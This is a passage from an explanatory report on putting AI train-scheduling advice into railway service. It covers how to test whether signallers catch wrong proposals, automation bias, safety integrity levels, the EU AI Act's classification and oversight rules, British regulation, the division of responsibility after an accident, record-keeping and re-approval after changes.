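An acceptance rate does not show whether signallers catch wrong proposals. If 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, a signaller who rejects exactly those ten has an acceptance rate of 90%. So does a signaller who accepts all ten and rejects ten good proposals. Richta's count of the recommendations that staff followed around Frankfurt has the same limitation.

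Trust scores measure an attitude, and *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that features of a task can change how much people rely on advice without changing how much they say they trust it. Müller also notes that saliency maps often raised trust without improving the joint performance of people and AI. Higher trust in the scheduler is welcome only if it is warranted, and a justification that exposes a real weakness in a proposal should lower trust in that proposal.

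Acceptance and trust cannot show that signallers catch errors, but both are worth recording. A sudden drop in acceptance could reveal a fault in the data, and low trust could explain why staff ignore good advice.

### When errors are rare

If a quarter of the proposals in a trial are wrong, signallers will probably look more alert than they would be in service, because they soon learn to expect errors. In service, a signaller using a good scheduler might accept hundreds of sound proposals before a wrong one appears, and each sound proposal makes careful checking seem less worthwhile.

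Earlier experiments support this concern. Balfe and colleagues cite one in which people looked up information less often when they had more automated support, and another in which people adjusted their monitoring to the automation's reliability. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) lists loss of vigilance and over-reliance among the risks of automatic train operation. In a Dutch simulation for the same report, traffic controllers' workload rose, so a railway cannot assume that automation will free up time for checking.

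Testing at a realistic error rate takes many hours of simulation. If one proposal in 100 is wrong and a signaller receives ten an hour, presenting 50 wrong proposals would take 500 hours. Catching one error may also make the signaller more alert to the next, so the most informative case is the first error after a long run of correct proposals, and each signaller can supply only one such case.

The railway can run two trials. The first would use frequent errors to compare the three displays. The second would test the best display on a larger group over several ordinary training sessions, with a single wrong proposal late in the series. Signallers should know that errors are possible, but not when to expect one. If they catch 80% of the wrong proposals in the first trial and 50% in the second, 50% is the better estimate of what they would catch during a shift.

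## Approving the system and assigning responsibility

Whether a 50% catch rate is acceptable depends on what other safeguards could stop a wrong proposal from causing an accident. A railway has to establish what these are before it puts a scheduler into service. In the EU, it does this under the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, in Implementing Regulation 402/2013. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

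The company making the change, usually the infrastructure manager, first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. To judge significance, the company considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether staff can monitor and reverse it, and how it combines with other recent changes. For a significant change, the company lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then reports on whether the company applied the method properly.

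A scheduler at the invented station presents several hazards, each with a different safeguard against an accident. If the scheduler proposes sending 2B into platform 2 while 1A is there, the interlocking refuses the route. If it proposes sending a train to a platform that the train is too wide for, only the checker, the signaller or the driver can stop it. If crossover 101 has failed, safety depends on the people who inspect it and authorise the movement.

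### Safety integrity levels

Railways base the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, on standards from CENELEC, a European standards body. EN 50126 covers a system's whole life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling, and EN 50716 covers software. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how often it may fail dangerously. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the hourly rates on which this table is based.

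| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

Nobody can test a program for 11,000 years, so the safety integrity level (SIL) also determines how rigorously developers must specify, write and test the program. On the Copenhagen metro, the interlocking is SIL 4 and the train door control is SIL 3.

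Railways usually require a much lower safety integrity level for an advisory scheduler than for the interlocking, or none at all, because a proposal for conflicting routes cannot cause a collision unless the interlocking also fails. This makes it easier to use AI for scheduling, since most AI cannot meet a high level. Seisenberger and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the CENELEC standards of the time did not in general allow AI-based systems to be certified. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom, a train and signalling manufacturer, write that current standards still do not fully address AI and that railways use it only where safety does not depend on it.

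They also point out that developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in AI models, which falls far short of these rates. A scheduler that is right 99% of the time and makes ten decisions an hour makes a wrong one every ten hours on average. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so at most one in 10,000 of those wrong decisions could be dangerous. A scheduler protected by the interlocking might meet that condition, because most of its mistakes only delay trains.

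### When the safety case relies on the signaller's check

The argument for a low level is weaker if the safety case counts the signaller as a protection. Suppose the scheduler proposes sending a train that is too wide into platform 2 once in 10,000 hours, and the railway can tolerate such a train entering the platform once in a million hours. If nothing else would stop the train, signallers must catch 99 of every 100 such proposals. If they catch 80%, a train enters wrongly once in 50,000 hours, which is 20 times the tolerable rate. If they catch 50%, it happens at 50 times the tolerable rate.

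Demonstrating a 99% catch rate is also hard. To be 95% confident of it, the railway would need signallers to catch 299 independent wrong proposals without missing one. If one proposal in 100 is wrong and signallers review ten an hour, this would take about 3,000 hours of simulation. The railway cannot instead use a catch rate measured on signallers working without the scheduler, because a screen that lists passed checks may make them more likely to accept a wrong proposal.

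It is better for a program to compare the train's width with the platform's limits than to depend on the signaller to do it. If the program has its own source for the dimensions, the railway can assign the safety level to it and keep the scheduler at a low level. The program is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

The railway can also limit where it uses the scheduler. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. For the invented station, the conditions could include working points and track circuits and confirmed dimensions for every train. Outside those conditions, the software should stop making proposals for the affected track.

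### Is a railway scheduler high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts most of its detailed requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. Under the amended text, a scheduler that only improves punctuality, with a working interlocking in place, is probably not high-risk. A scheduler whose failure could endanger people may be high-risk, but the Act's detailed requirements would still not apply to it directly.

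A scheduler can count as AI even if it does not learn from data. The amendment's list of AI types, which is for the bodies that assess AI systems, includes search and optimisation. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some programs that only speed up or approximate traditional optimisation. A railway that uses an exact solver should therefore record why it thinks the Act does or does not apply.

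The Act has two ways of classifying a system as high-risk, one of which, Article 6(2), relies on a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out, but it does not cover railways. Even for roads, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed.

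Article 6(1) is the relevant provision for railways. It covers AI that is a product under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Section B of that annex includes the EU's railway interoperability directive. A scheduler supplied as part of signalling equipment is more likely to meet these conditions than one running on a separate office computer.

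Under the amended Article 6, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, illustrate the difference with home heating. AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, but AI that optimises only the heating schedule is not, because its failure would just make the home uncomfortable or raise the bills.

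A scheduler behind a working interlocking is like the heating schedule, because its failure mostly causes delay. If signallers also use it to decide which trains may pass a failed signal, it is closer to the combustion control. The safety case is therefore relevant to the legal classification. If a railway counts the signaller's check as protection against dangerous proposals, it has accepted that the scheduler can produce them, and will find it harder to argue that the scheduler is not a safety component.

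| Provision | Effect on a railway scheduler | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) and Annex I | High-risk if it meets the conditions on safety and third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 6(2) and Annex III | None, because railways are not on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 106 | The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in certain future rail rules | 27 July 2026 |
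| Article 14 on human oversight | Indirect, through those rail rules | No date yet |

The last row follows from Article 2(2), which exempts high-risk systems covered by Section B from most of the Act. Mainly Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 still apply. Article 60a lets member states allow trials in real conditions under a plan agreed with the competent authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 106* page, the requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain rail rules about AI safety components. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that many railway uses of AI are high-risk and so face strict requirements for transparency and human oversight.

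### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 still matters as a guide to what future rail rules may contain. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions.

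Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a signaller who knows about it can still miss a wrong proposal when they have 15 seconds to read it. A railway that wants to meet the purpose of Article 14 of the EU AI Act should show that signallers have the time, information and authority to reject a proposal, and should measure how often they catch wrong ones.

Article 4, as amended, sets a general duty that already covers schedulers that are AI systems but not high-risk. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, taking account of their training and the setting in which they use it. For signallers, this could include practice with proposals that pass every automatic check but are still wrong.

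### The British position

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, says in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) that it will apply existing safety law instead of introducing rules for particular technologies. It expects companies to include AI risks in their safety management systems, the procedures they use to control all their risks. British operators must already have such a system and hold a safety certificate or authorisation approved by the regulator, according to its *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*.

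This approach suits a scheduler whose risks depend mostly on how people use it, because the same assessment can cover the software, the staff and the interlocking. But each railway must work out for itself what evidence is sufficient. A review of the main railway safety regulations found low awareness of existing standards and guidance. The regulator planned to publish a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026 and, by the end of December, updated guidance on how the regulations and the common safety method apply to AI.

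The International Railway Safety Council's *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents principles from research by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). The principles are intended to help AI improve people's decisions and reduce the risk that it makes them worse. They are guidance, so a railway would have to include them in its own procedures to make them binding on staff and suppliers.

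### Who answers for a bad decision

Suppose the signaller accepts the proposal, but 1A turns out to be too wide for platform 2 and hits the platform edge. Three parties may be held responsible.

The infrastructure manager has the broadest responsibility. It must control the risks of its operation, including those from software it buys. It also chose the scheduler, supplied the platform data, set the objective and decided how long signallers would have to respond.

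The supplier is liable for defects under its contract and possibly under product liability law. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury and some damage to property, but not the cost of delayed trains.

The signaller is accountable to the employer for following the rules and may be prosecuted after a serious accident. In December 2016, a German court sentenced the signaller at Bad Aibling to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide. He had broken clear rules, but the investigators also criticised the control panel and the rule book.

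In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns more broadly that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, even if that person had little control over what happened. A signaller who has 15 seconds to read a proposal and no way to look up the train's width could be in that position. The acceptance would be recorded under the signaller's name, even though the missing platform data might have passed through several departments.

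People check more carefully when they are responsible for the result, which is a good reason to keep some responsibility with the signaller. But being responsible does not give signallers the time or information they need to check. The option to reject a proposal is a real choice only if rejecting is as easy as accepting. Signallers will learn to accept proposals if managers question every rejection and no acceptances, and they will stop using the scheduler if managers punish every acceptance that goes wrong.

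A better approach is to divide responsibility by claim before the system enters service. For 1A and 2B, the infrastructure manager would be responsible for the track data, the objective and the decision to rely on the checker, while the supplier would be responsible for software faults. The signaller would be responsible for confirming that the failed train will stay in platform 1, provided they had enough time and a way to find out. A court would not have to follow this division, but the division would show what the railway had asked of each party.

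### The record for each proposal

Investigators can apply that division of responsibility only if they know what the signaller saw and when. The software should therefore record every proposal, including those the signaller rejects or leaves unanswered.

| Part of the record | Entry for 1A and 2B |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Train positions, track state, restrictions and forecasts at 09:58:00, with the source and age of each |
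| Versions | Scheduler, solver, trained model, checker, objective weights, timetable and interlocking data |
| Claims | Both routes available in this order, no conflict or deadlock, one minute better than 2B first if 1A arrives on time |
| Check results | All passed at 09:59:05 and again at 09:59:45, with the items left to the signaller |
| Screen | The exact display from 09:59:05, and any details the signaller opened |
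| Decision and time | Failed train confirmed at 09:59:25, proposal accepted at 09:59:40 |

The record must contain the proposal as well as the inputs, because rerunning the solver later might not reproduce what the signaller saw. A solver with a 60-second limit may search further on a faster computer and return a different plan. The checker should give the same answer every time, so an investigator can rerun it to confirm its results.

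Where the AI Act's requirements apply directly, companies must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for a railway, since the official report on the Tempi collision came out two years after the accident. The railway should also keep the logs out of routine performance reviews, because signallers who know they are ranked by acceptance rate have a reason to accept proposals they doubt.

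### What has to be approved again

An approval covers particular software, data and conditions of use. The common safety method requires the railway to assess later changes, and to consider small changes together so that a series of minor updates does not go unassessed. How much of the assessment the railway has to repeat depends on which claims the change could affect.

| Change | What to repeat |
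|---|---|
| Trained model that only gives the solver hints | Tests on recorded disruptions, comparing solving times and optimality gaps |
| Trained model that chooses the movements | All the simulated disruptions, and a review of the conditions in which it may operate |
| Objective weights | Management approval and the check that the scheduler treats operators equally |
| Timetable | Data checks, plus tests on disruptions if traffic grows or new types of train appear |
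| Interlocking data | The comparison between the checker's model and the installed data, before any new proposal for that area |
| Checker | Its verification and the independent assessment |
| Signaller's screen | The trial with signallers |
| Use during degraded working | The whole risk assessment and the classification under the AI Act |

A timetable change can alter a recommendation's margin even if the software stays the same. If 2B were due clear at 10:09 instead of 10:07, sending 1A first would cause seven minutes of delay and sending 2B first would still cause ten. 2B should then go first only if 1A is more than 90 seconds late, instead of 30. A scheduler that recalculates this limit for each proposal needs no new approval, but engineers should test that the screen shows the new limit.

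Frequent retraining is harder to manage. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining a model may also mean revising its operational design domain, which is slow and expensive. The railway and its assessors could agree in advance which changes need only a fixed set of tests, and all other changes would go through a full assessment. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems in service before the rules take effect are exempt, but a significant design change can end that exemption.

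The railway should keep the last approved version ready in case an update fails. Before restoring it, engineers must confirm that it still matches the current timetable and interlocking data.
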